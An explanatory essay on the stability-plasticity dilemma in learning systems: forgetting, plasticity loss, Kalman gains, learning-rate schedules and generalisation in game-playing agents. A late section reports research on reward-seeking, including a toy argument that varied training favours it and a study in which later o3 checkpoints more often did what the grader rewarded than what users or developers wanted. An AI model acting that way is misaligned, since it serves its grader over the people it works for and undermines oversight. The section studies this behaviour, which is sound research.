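# The stability-plasticity dilemma: why learning systems tuned to a fixed environment adapt poorly to change

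## What stability and plasticity mean and how they are measured

Any system that keeps learning has to change in response to new experience and also keep what it already knows. The conflict between these demands is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Plasticity is the ability to learn from new data, and stability means keeping earlier abilities while learning continues. The dilemma got its name in research on the brain, and machine learning researchers now study it too because engineers want programs that keep learning after release.

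Stephen Grossberg named the stability-plasticity dilemma. *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) traces the name to a paper he published in 1980 and illustrates the dilemma with the example of a person who can learn to recognise a new friend without forgetting the faces of family and old friends. *The Link between Brain Learning, Attention, and Consciousness* (Grossberg, 1999) used nearly the same example and added that many learning algorithms of the time would fail at this task. Grossberg's solution was a network that changes its memories only when a new input matches them well enough. But he thinks some kinds of learning should replace old memories, such as learning to control the arm, because the settings that move an infant's arm are no use to an adult.

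### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Feed in a picture of a handwritten digit, and arithmetic on the pixels and the weights produces a guess. Training needs a set of examples with known answers (the training data) and a measure of how wrong the guesses are on average, which is the error or loss. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, pictures the loss as a landscape: every possible setting of the weights is a point on the ground, and the height at that point is the loss. Gradient descent is a way of walking downhill. At each step the training program works out the slope for every weight and moves the weight against it:

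new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight moves to 0.48. The learning rate sets how large the step is for a given slope. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) explains that too high a rate can make the weights swing back and forth around the low point or move away from it, and that a very low rate makes training extremely slow.

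A network can get its training examples right by memorising them, so engineers judge it on test data, which are examples held back from training. This is fair only if the test data resemble what the network will meet in use. Most methods make a stronger assumption. As Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) point out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, ordinary supervised learning treats every example as an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution. A source of data like this, whose statistics do not change over time, is called a fixed, or stationary, environment.

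In a fixed environment, a network stays stable almost automatically. Examples of every kind keep appearing, so if one update damages its recognition of handwritten sevens, the next few sevens repair it. When the data arrive in blocks, the network stops seeing earlier kinds of examples, so the damage isn't repaired. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made twenty tasks from handwritten digits, rotating the images by a different fixed angle for each task, and trained a small network on 1,000 examples of each. After one pass through all the examples shuffled together, the network's average accuracy was 83 percent. After one pass through the same examples one task at a time, it was 53 percent.

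The dilemma arises because old and new tasks share the same weights. An update that lowers the error on new examples moves the weights away from the values learned from old ones, and plain gradient descent does not correct for the resulting increase in error on the old examples. Taking smaller steps or freezing some weights slows both forgetting and new learning. The extremes are a network with all its weights frozen, which retains everything but cannot learn, and a network that fits only the most recent data.

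### Three failures in a post office

Suppose an American post office has a neural network that learned from American envelopes to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. It gets 90 percent of new American digits right. The post office then lends the network to a German post office. Many Germans write the 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it look like a 7 to Americans.

If nobody retrains the network, it takes nearly every German 1 for a 7 but still gets the 7s right, so it scores about 50 percent, no better than chance. This is poor performance after a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is now given. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the same problem in real products, where models do very well on test data and then fail badly in use. The low score does not show that the network has trouble learning, because it has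 not been trained on the German digits.

If the Germans then train the network on German envelopes and its score hardly moves, or climbs far more slowly than that of a new network with random weights, the network has lost plasticity. The comparison with a new network is needed because German 1s and 7s might simply be hard to tell apart, in which case the new network would struggle too. *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison to distinguish loss of plasticity from forgetting. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes two forms of the loss. The network may be unable to reduce its error even on the German envelopes it is training on, or it may master those and still do badly on German envelopes it has never seen.

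Suppose instead that the German training goes well and the network scores 88 percent on German envelopes, but its score on American envelopes falls to 70 percent. This loss is called forgetting, or usually catastrophic forgetting when it is sharp.

The three are easy to mix up because a single low score cannot tell them apart. A network that scores 50 on German envelopes might learn German digits in an afternoon or never learn them, and only further training can show which. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the immediate drop after a change separately from the later adaptation, which it scores by how well, how fast and how far the program recovers. It also found that the ranking of methods depended on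 which part of the environment had changed, both in published benchmarks and in its own small grid worlds. A claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" should therefore be read as applying to the shifts that were tested.

### Scoring a sequence of tasks

The usual setting for measuring forgetting is continual learning, in which training goes on through a sequence of tasks. After each task the experimenters test the network on all of them, which gives a table of scores. Write a(t,i) for the score on task i after training on task t. Let American digits be task 1, German digits task 2 and the digits of some third country task 3, with invented scores:

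| Training finished | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | 50 | |
| Task 2 | | 88 | 50 |
| Task 3 | 70 | 82 | 84 |

The two measures below do not need the empty cells.

Backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced along with the table, measures stability. For each task except the last, take the score at the very end and subtract the score just after the network learned that task, then average. With T tasks:

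backward transfer = average of a(T,i) − a(i,i), for i = 1 to T−1

Here task 1 fell from 90 to 70 and task 2 from 88 to 82, an average change of −13 points. The value can be positive if learning later tasks improves performance on earlier ones.

Forward transfer is meant to capture the other half of the dilemma. In the form that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, use, it is the gain from exposure to a task, meaning the score just after training on the task minus the score just before:

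forward transfer = average of a(i,i) − a(i−1,i), for i = 2 to T

Task 2 rose from 50 to 88 and task 3 from 50 to 84. The average of 38 and 34 is +36.

The term "forward transfer" also covers at least two other quantities. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined it as the score on a task before any training on it, minus the score of a network with random weights. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same definition. If a random network scores 50 on tasks 2 and 3, forward transfer in this sense is zero, meaning that the American digits gave no head start. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead takes the score just after training on a task and subtracts the score of a separate network trained on that task alone. If such networks score 92 and 91, forward transfer is the average of −4 and −7, or −5.5, meaning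 that earlier training did harm. The same network can therefore have a forward transfer of +36, 0 or −5.5, so a reader has to find out which definition is being used.

Backward transfer can also be misleading, because a network that has learned little has little to forget. In the rotated-digit experiment, the sequentially trained network had a backward transfer of −8 points with one pass through each task and −40 with five. Its average score just after learning each task, calculated from the formulas, was about 61 percent with one pass and 81 percent with five. The extra training made the network better at each task when it first learned it, but lowered its final average accuracy from 53 to 43 percent. If the post-office network were frozen after task 1, its backward transfer would be exactly zero. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues,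 2026) warns that an agent can look stable because it has stopped updating.

So one wants both numbers. But the two are not independent, as Kim and colleagues point out, because a(i,i) appears in both, once with a minus sign and once with a plus. Raise a(2,2) from 88 to 92 and leave everything else alone. Backward transfer falls from −13 to −15 and forward transfer rises from +36 to +38. Some of the trade-off that shows up when researchers plot one against the other is therefore arithmetic. (Kim and colleagues also find that the verdict changes with the part of the model at which one takes the score.)

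### Probing a copy

The other way to measure plasticity is to leave the training sequence alone and test the network on something outside it. For example, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models, which learn to predict the next fragment of a text, on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion fragments of each. At the end of every round, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion fragments of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded the copy's loss on held-out Vietnamese text every 95 steps. They then discarded the copy and continued training the original, which was never trained on Vietnamese.

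Each probe measures the area under the copy's loss curve, and a smaller area means faster learning. For example, if one copy has losses of 8, 4, 3 and 3 at four equally spaced moments and another has 8, 6, 4 and 3, both start and end at the same loss. But the sums, which approximate the areas, are 18 and 21, so the second copy learned more slowly. If the area grows from round to round, the model is becoming harder to train, as these models eventually did.

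The area also depends on where the curve begins, so a copy that starts at 6 because it learned something useful from the other languages will have a smaller area even if it learns no faster. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by measuring the proportion of the initial loss that a fixed number of steps removes. A network whose loss falls from 2.0 to 1.0 has removed half of it, while one whose loss falls from 0.4 to 0.1 has removed three quarters, although the absolute drop is much smaller. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same proportion, but builds its probe from the network's own current predictions plus random offsets, so that every version of the network starts with roughly the same loss.

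Lyle and colleagues had earlier used an extreme form of "new" data. They trained copies of a network to reproduce the output of another, randomly initialised network, after multiplying that output by 100,000 and taking the sine. This makes the targets close to random numbers. Each copy trained for 2,000 steps. They defined loss of plasticity as the difference between how well the network does on such tasks at a given point in training and how well it did at the start.

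Probes and transfer scores can give different results for the same network. Forward transfer uses only the score at the end of training on a task, while a probe uses the whole learning curve. If the post-office network needs five passes to learn German digits instead of one, and the engineers allow it five, it still reaches 88 and forward transfer stays at +36, but the area under a probe's loss curve grows. Forward transfer also depends on which tasks come next. If the later ones are easier, it rises with no change in the network's ability to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues preferred a probe for this reason, since scoring plasticity on the training sequence works only when the tasks are equally hard. The task-exposure form also penalises a good head start. If American training had already brought the network to 80 on German digits, the gain on that task would be 8 instead of 38 and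 the average would drop to +21, even though the network would be no less able to learn.

A probe does not measure forgetting, because the copy is discarded without being tested on the old tasks. Its result also depends on the data used in the probe. Wang and colleagues construct a network that gradient descent cannot improve at all on one particular task, at any learning rate, even though the network scores nearly the best possible value on two widely used indicators of plasticity. Those indicators are calculated from the network's responses to the inputs, without using the answers it has to learn. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues chose Vietnamese because it is unlike the eight training languages, so the copy would have something new to learn. Because French, Spanish and Portuguese were among those eight, a probe in Italian would also have measured a large head start from earlier training.

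## A running average in a fixed and in a changing world

For a learning system that stores a single number, one can calculate the trade-off between stability and plasticity exactly. Suppose a sensor reports the temperature of a cold store once a minute. Each reading is the true temperature plus a random error, called noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². (Variance is the average squared error, so if readings are typically off by about 1 degree, σ² is about 1.) A program keeps an estimate of the temperature and corrects it after every reading:

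estimate ← estimate + α(observation − estimate)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With α = 0.5 the estimate moves halfway towards each new reading, and with α = 0.05 it moves a twentieth of the way.

Take the case where the true temperature stays constant. After each reading, the error in the estimate is (1−α) times the old error plus α times the noise in the new reading. The two are independent, so their variances add. If V is the variance of the estimate's error, each reading turns V into (1−α)²V + α²σ². V stops changing when it equals this expression, and solving for V gives

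V = ασ² / (2−α)

For α = 0.5 this is 0.33σ², and for α = 0.05 it is 0.026σ². The slower program is much steadier.

Now somebody leaves the door open and the temperature jumps by 10 degrees. On average, each reading removes a fraction α of the remaining gap between the estimate and the new temperature, so after n readings the gap is 10 × (1−α)^n. After five readings it is 0.31 degrees for α = 0.5 and 7.7 degrees for α = 0.05. The slower program needs 68 readings to get as close as the faster one gets in five. Raising α closes the gap faster but makes the estimate noisier when the temperature is steady.

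### The best rule if nothing changes

If the temperature never changes, a shrinking α works better than any constant one. Using α = 1/t for reading number t gives the ordinary average of all the readings so far, which has the lowest variance of any weighted average whose weights add up to 1. For t independent readings, each with variance σ², the variance of a weighted average is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and that sum is smallest when every weight is 1/t. The variance is then σ²/t, which keeps falling towards zero as t grows.

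After 1,000 readings the variance of the average is 0.001σ². If the temperature then jumps, the new readings have to outweigh 1,000 old ones. After m more readings, the gap between the average and the new temperature is the jump times 1000/(1000+m), so a jump of 10 degrees still leaves a gap of 9.95 degrees after five readings. Closing half the gap takes 1,000 more readings, and reducing it to 0.31 degrees takes 31,000. If the jump came after a million readings, closing half the gap would take another million.

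This is how tuning a system to a fixed environment makes it less adaptable. The rule α = 1/t gives the smallest possible error at every moment if nothing changes, but only by giving each new reading less influence than the last. The jump itself causes a 10-degree error under every rule, the same kind of failure the post office had when it lent out its network. The slow recovery is a separate failure, a loss of plasticity, and it gets worse the longer the program has been running.

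The proof that equal weights are best assumes that the readings are independent, which they may not be even in a fixed environment. Suppose the cold store alternates forever between 100 minutes at 0 degrees and 100 minutes at 10 degrees. The environment is fixed in the sense that its long-run statistics never change. The ordinary average settles near 5, so it is wrong by about 5 degrees nearly all the time, while a program with α = 0.5 is within a degree of the truth, apart from noise, four readings after each switch. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver showed this with a small artificial problem on which following the current best answer beat any algorithm that converges to a final one. They found the same in a program learning to play Go.

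### A target that drifts

Slow drift is an intermediate case between a constant temperature and a sudden jump. Suppose the true temperature changes every minute by a small random amount with variance q, and call the noise variance r instead of σ², as engineers usually do. The best learning rate depends on how q compares with r. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced in the early 1960s, calculates this rate, known as the gain, K.

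Before a reading arrives, the drift has added q to the variance of the estimate's error, so the variance is P = V + q. The filter sets K = P/(P+r), which is close to 1 when the estimate is much less certain than the reading and close to 0 when it is much more certain. After the reading, the variance falls to (1−K)P, which works out as Kr. Once the filter has settled down, V is the same after every reading, so V = Kr and P = Kr + q. Putting these into V = (1−K)P gives Kr = (1−K)(Kr+q), which simplifies to

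K² / (1−K) = q / r

Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives the solution for K and measures memory by how many readings it takes for an old reading's weight to fall to a tenth of the newest one's.

| q/r | Best K | Memory, in readings | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unlimited | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 23 | 0.095r |
| 1 | 0.618 | 2.4 | 0.618r |

The first row is a limit that the filter approaches over time, since a filter that started with a gain of zero would never update its estimate. Sabatini (2026), in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?*, shows that with q = 0 the gain is exactly 1/t, so the ordinary average is a Kalman filter for a world without drift. He then simulated 51 measurements of a quantity whose drift variance was 100 times the noise variance. The right gain in this case is 0.99, but in a filter with q = 0 the gain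 had dropped to about 0.02 by the last measurement, according to his formulas, and the filter's estimates lagged far behind.

Sabatini advises that an engineer who has to guess the drift is usually safer guessing too high. This holds at least for the values in the table. A constant gain K gives an error variance of (K²r + (1−K)²q) / (K(2−K)). If q/r is 1, a gain of 0.095 gives a variance of 4.6r, more than seven times the best possible. A gain of 0.618 when q/r is 0.01 gives 0.45r, a bit under five times the best possible.

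### Do people adjust their learning rates?

A constant K is best only if the amounts of drift and noise are constant. If they vary, the learner has to estimate them as it goes. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people do this. Eighteen people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. Each rectangle displayed the reward for choosing it correctly, and these rewards varied at random, so the choices revealed how likely each person thought each colour was. For example, somebody who takes green for 60 points over blue for 40 must think green has at least a 40 percent chance of being correct.

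In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the favoured colour was correct 80 percent of the time, but it switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. The researchers fitted the running-average rule's α to each person's choices in each phase. Learning rates were higher in the volatile phase (t = 2.91 with 17 degrees of freedom, p < 0.005). A program that inferred the volatility from the outcomes, with no learning rate fitted to anyone's behaviour, predicted 87 percent of the choices. Behrens and colleagues report in their supplement that running averages with fitted rates predicted nearly as many, 85 percent with one rate per person and 86 percent with one per person per phase. In another experiment, reported in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, the average fitted rate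 rose from 0.39 with no volatility to 0.55 with low and 0.75 with high volatility.

This work is open to challenge because K depends on noise as well as drift. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, point out that both make outcomes more surprising, but drift calls for a higher learning rate and noise for a lower one. The volatility experiments did not manipulate noise, and with binary outcomes they could not have varied it separately, because the probability of a binary outcome determines its variance. So a person who seems insensitive to volatility may instead be misjudging noise. A learner can in principle tell the two apart because drift increases the correlation between successive outcomes and noise reduces it.

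Later experiments in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (McCoy and Lawson, 2025) varied both how often the environment changed and how noisy it was. People looked for a coin under one of two cups, and the better cup changed either three or seven times in a block of 135 trials. In the first experiment, with 80 people, more frequent changes raised learning rates, but only when noise was low. In the second, with 152 people, this held only for learning from losses. More noise did not lower learning rates in either experiment, contrary to the formula.

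In *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) got clearer results from a task in which 2,532 people moved a bucket to catch bags dropped by a hidden bird. The learning rate is how far a person moves the bucket divided by how far the last bag missed it, so measuring it requires no model of how people choose. On average, people moved further for a given miss when the bird wandered more and less far when the wind scattered the bags more, as the Kalman filter would. But the researchers classed 315 people as responding in the opposite way to the bird's movement and 349 as responding in the opposite way to the wind.

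Some tasks don't show even the average effect. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults learned more slowly in the volatile setting, although the best strategy was to learn faster. They coped by choosing more randomly. People probably do tend to adjust in the right direction when feedback shows them the size of their error, but much less reliably when it shows only whether they were right.

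### Learning-rate schedules

The running average also describes the training of a single weight. Suppose the loss is a bowl, ½h(weight − target)², where h is the steepness of the bowl, and suppose the training program sees only noisy observations of the target. The slope is then h(weight − observation), and a step of gradient descent is

new weight = old weight + learning rate × h × (observation − old weight)

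This is the running average with α = learning rate × h. The slopes in real training are noisy because the program calculates each one from a small batch of examples. With a constant learning rate, the weights therefore keep jittering around the low point. Lowering the rate near the end reduces the jitter.

Engineers plan these changes in advance as a learning-rate schedule. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small language model for European languages, gives a typical one. The learning rate rose linearly to 0.0025 over the first 6,000 of 715,000 steps (the warm-up), stayed constant until the last 10 percent of training, then fell linearly to zero. Many other models use cosine decay, in which the rate falls along a smooth curve from the end of warm-up to the end of training. How the decay ends matters. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), changing the end of the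 decay, for example by letting the rate fall further, improved all 15 runs based on the recipe for the OLMo-3 model, in which the rate stopped above zero. It improved only 1 of 8 runs based on the recipe for Marin, in which the rate already fell to zero.

When the learning rate decays in a straight line to zero, its value at step t is the maximum rate times (T−t)/(T−W), where W is the length of the warm-up and T is the total number of steps. An engineer has to choose T before training starts. After T the rate is zero, which is the right gain only if nothing worth learning arrives later. The ordinary average makes a weaker assumption about the future. Its steps, 1/t, shrink but add up to infinity, so the average eventually closes any gap.

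If new data do arrive, the obvious remedy is to restart by raising the learning rate again. In the cold store, this means setting t back to 1 after the jump. The first new reading then replaces the old estimate completely, and after five readings the error has variance σ²/5, whereas without the restart the gap would still be 9.95 degrees. But if there was no jump, the restart discards 1,000 readings and raises the variance from 0.001σ² to σ², so it helps only when the world has changed enough. In *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023) worked out the best schedules for data whose distribution changes, and found that these typically raise the learning rate when it shifts.

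Language models show the cost of restarts. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model whose learning rate had decayed to a small value needed a new warm-up to adapt best to a new dataset, and that the new warm-up could make it forget more of the old one. The paper's alternative is an "infinite" schedule, which warms up once, settles at a constant rate and decays only in a short final phase. The engineers save a copy of the model just before that phase. They release the decayed version and continue training from the saved copy, so that no second warm-up is necessary. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports that such schedules also cope better with distribution shift than cosine decay. In a related finding, *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports better results from later training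 on particular tasks when the original training leaves out the decay. (Decay is therefore a possible confound in any comparison of how well models adapt after different amounts of training.)

### Where the analogy breaks down

Warm-up has no counterpart in the running average, whose first step should be the largest. The bowl formula suggests why networks differ. If learning rate × h is more than 2, each step overshoots the target by more than the distance it started from, so the weight moves further and further from it. A network's steepness differs by direction and changes during training, so a low rate at the start is a precaution. Because steepness differs by direction, a network also has no single α. With a learning rate of 0.01, a direction with h = 50 has an α of 0.5, and old data loses its influence within a few steps. A direction with h = 0.5 has an α of 0.005 and averages over hundreds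 of steps.

Raising the step size α always makes a running average responsive again. Raising the step size in a neural network can fail to do this, partly because a step of the same size has less effect as the weights grow.

The biggest difference between the cold store and a network is that the cold store has only one temperature at a time, so nothing is lost by replacing the old estimate once the temperature has moved. A network is supposed to keep its old answers. Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 5. Its output for task A is their sum, 10, which is correct. Its output for task B is the first weight alone, which should be 9. Training on B by gradient descent raises the first weight to 9 and leaves the second at 5, because the second has no effect on B. The answer to A is now 14. A smaller learning rate would only have delayed this. Yet the weights 9 and 1 would have solved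 both tasks. If B had instead required the first weight minus the second to equal 4, training would have moved the weights to 7 and 3, and the answer to A would still be 10. What the network forgets depends on the direction of the steps as well as their size, and a learning-rate schedule controls only the size.

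## Game-playing agents tested on levels they never trained on

The cold-store program had to get only one number right. In a network, training also determines which features of the input the output depends on. Training in a fixed environment reinforces any feature that predicts well there, even if it doesn't predict well anywhere else. In the post office, a long upstroke was a good sign of a 7 as long as all the envelopes were American. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut.

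Suppose a learner answers yes-or-no questions using two cues. Cue A is right 90 percent of the time in every environment. Cue B is right 98 percent of the time in the training environment but only 20 percent of the time after a change. A learner that picks the cue with the better training record picks B, and its score falls from 98 to 20 percent after the change. Using both cues doesn't help if their errors are independent, because B is right in 84 percent of the training cases where the two disagree, so the best rule in training is to follow B every time. More training in the same environment only makes the learner more confident in B.

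If half the training examples come from each environment, B is right (98 + 20)/2 = 59 percent of the time and A is still right 90 percent of the time, so the learner picks A. If the changed environment supplies a fraction p of the examples, B is right 98 − 78p percent of the time, which drops below 90 once p exceeds 8/78, so a share of just over 10 percent is enough. Switching from B to A lowers accuracy by 8 points in the original environment and raises it by 70 in the changed one.

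A learner that could tell the two environments apart would avoid even this loss by following B in the first and A in the second.

### CoinRun

Researchers in reinforcement learning used to test most agents (programs that learn by acting) on the same games they had trained on, so they could not tell from these tests whether an agent had learned a shortcut. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that separates training levels from test levels. A character must get from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only reward.

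A program generates each level from a number called the seed. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then sets features such as the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, so the experimenters could train on as many levels as they liked and test on others.

They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth got a new level in every game, about two million in all. Every agent practised for 256 million time steps, however many levels it had, and then played new levels without further training. The team repeated all this five times with fresh training sets, using a small network and then a larger one. The scores are the percentage of levels solved:

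| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed a third of the new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the gap between their success rates on practised and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to less than 2 for the small network and 0.3 for the larger one.

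The number of training levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those mazes and 87 percent of new ones. The gap closed only when agents trained on 128,000 mazes.

The scores on new levels, like the post-office network's first score on German envelopes, measure performance before any retraining. The shift is mild because the same generator made both the training and test levels.

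### Procgen and what came after

A year later Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to a set of 16 games called Procgen, training agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

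In another experiment, the team gave agents the same levels in the same order every time. An agent started on level 1, moved to the next level when it succeeded and returned to level 1 when it failed. This setup roughly imitates training on Atari games, the field's standard test at the time. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the team shuffled the sequence, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing of general use.

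*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that trained for 20 billion steps, about 80 times as many as the CoinRun agents, and reached 71 percent of the maximum score in a much more complicated game. Variety in training now comes from different tasks as well as from different levels of one game. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of environments used in reinforcement learning for current language models at about a million.

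With so many tasks, developers also have to decide how often to use each. The developers of *Avalon-M1* (2026), a language model, trained a version of it on 2.2 million tasks from 147 environments. About 85 percent of the tasks came from just 22 science and education environments, so drawing tasks at random would have taken most of the training from those. Their program instead chose an environment first and then a task within it. It favored environments where the model's performance was changing quickly, and used an environment less once the model had stopped improving there.

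The number of environments can still overstate their variety, because two tasks that look different may need the same skill. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues for choosing training environments by the abilities they demand, rather than by comparing their descriptions, as earlier work often did.

The training algorithm has changed much less. Cobbe's team used PPO, and variants of it are still in heavy use. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) attributes this to researchers being unable to turn benchmark scores into agreed rankings of algorithms. He thinks people care about benchmark games only to learn whether an improvement carries over to some other problem. Procgen tests whether an agent can handle new levels of a game it knows, which is much easier to measure.

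### Domain randomisation and its price

No simulator matches the real world exactly, so engineers who train robots in simulation know in advance that the environment will change. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which means varying properties of the simulator such as colours, lighting, weights and friction, in the hope that the real world will fall somewhere inside the range. This makes any cue that depends on one particular setting less reliable during training.

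Cobbe and colleagues covered random rectangles of each picture in CoinRun with random colours, and agents trained on 500 levels then did better on new ones. In some runs the program occasionally replaced the agent's chosen move with a random one, which improved scores on new levels more than the coloured rectangles or a penalty on large weights did. Presumably the random moves put the agent in positions it would never have reached by repeating a route that worked.

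In the CoinRun table, both networks also scored lower in training when the levels were more varied. The small network solved 99.5 percent of its levels when it had only 100, and 90.9 percent when every level was new, a drop of 8.6 points. The larger network's score dropped by 1.3 points. Training time was the same in every case, so some of the small network's drop may come from having too little practice for a harder task.

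How much performance an agent gives up to work across environments also depends on what it can perceive. A walking robot that can't sense how slippery the floor is has to use one gait for all floors, which will be worse on any particular floor than a gait designed for it. A robot that can work out the friction from its first few steps can choose a gait to suit the floor. Retraining the robot on each new floor is less dependable, since simulated walkers can lose the ability to relearn when the friction changes.

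### When more training improves both

In these experiments, getting better at one thing did not always make agents worse at others. In a harder variant of CoinRun, where agents collect several coins scattered over platforms, those trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on these levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 1,600 levels scored lower on their training levels (10.4) but higher on new ones (8.9). With unlimited training levels, the scores were 16.0 and 15.9, so these agents did better on levels they had never seen than the first group did on its 100 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think that the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones. They also saw training scores rise with the number of levels in many of the Procgen games.

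Longer training also helped, as long as the levels kept changing. The platform agents with unlimited levels were still learning after 2 billion steps, and after about 6 billion they averaged 20 points. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder similarly argues that ever longer training worked for language models because almost every new web page contained something new, so the models could not rely on memorisation alone.

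A larger network can also improve scores on both training levels and new ones if the training levels are varied enough. With 4,000 CoinRun levels, the larger network beat the small one by 7.5 points on the training levels and by 17.5 on new ones. With 100 levels, it had no advantage on either. In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues compared a network with versions that had roughly 4 and 16 times as many weights, and the larger versions learned faster and did better on new levels.

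Lambert describes how some developers now build a general model by training a specialist model for each domain, then training a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. This works only if one network can hold several specialisms at once.

Specialisation reduces generality under particular conditions. The network may be too small for the variety of environments it encounters, or its training may be too short. The best behaviour in one environment may be wrong in another that the learner cannot tell apart from it. Or the training data may be too narrow, in which case a bigger network will not help.

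### What variety does not remove

Varied training levels prevent an agent from learning a shortcut only if the variation makes that shortcut fail. CoinRun's generator varied the obstacles and the terrain, but it put the coin at the right-hand end of every level. An agent that runs to the right and ignores the coin therefore gets the same reward as one that looks for it, whether there are 100 levels or two million. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that learned to run right and ignore the coin. The near-perfect scores in the last row of the table could come from either behaviour, and telling them apart requires levels with the coin somewhere else.

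Varied training may also encourage some unwanted strategies. One is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the training program will reward and does that, whatever the task's designer intended. This strategy works in every environment. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and co-authors, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same total amount of training, more variety favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

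A hypothetical calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 training updates, each from a single environment, and each update makes every strategy that earns reward there 1 percent more likely relative to those that fail. Each environment has a trick that works only there and starts out 1,000 times as likely as a general strategy that works everywhere. If all the updates come from one environment, both strategies gain equally, and the trick stays 1,000 times as likely. If 100 updates come from each of ten environments, each trick gains from 100 updates and the general strategy gains from all 1,000. The 900 extra updates raise the general strategy's odds relative to each trick by a factor of 1.01^900, or about 7,700, which is enough to overtake it. With three environments, the factor would be only about 760, and the tricks would stay ahead.

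The calculation assumes that every update has the same strength, but in practice updates weaken as an agent comes to succeed nearly every time. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a separate toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still prevail if training is diverse enough.

Some evidence from a real model suggests that reward-seeking grows during training. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions more often did what the grader would reward. But the later versions had also had more training of every kind, so this doesn't show that variety was the cause.

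### When earlier training hinders new learning

In the game experiments, training stops before the agent meets new levels. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training continues. They tested whether a network that has learned from simulations of the standard model of cosmology can more easily learn about universes that depart from it. Such universes often take far more computation to simulate, so it would be useful if the network needed fewer of those simulations.

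The network's input was a power spectrum, 79 numbers that describe how unevenly matter is spread at different scales. From this it had to estimate the settings of the simulated universe, such as σ8, which measures how strongly matter clumps together. The researchers pre-trained it on 22,000 simulations of standard universes, in which neutrinos (very light particles) have no mass. They then fine-tuned it on at most about 1,400 simulations in which neutrinos do have mass, which the network also had to estimate. For comparison, they trained new networks on the second set alone.

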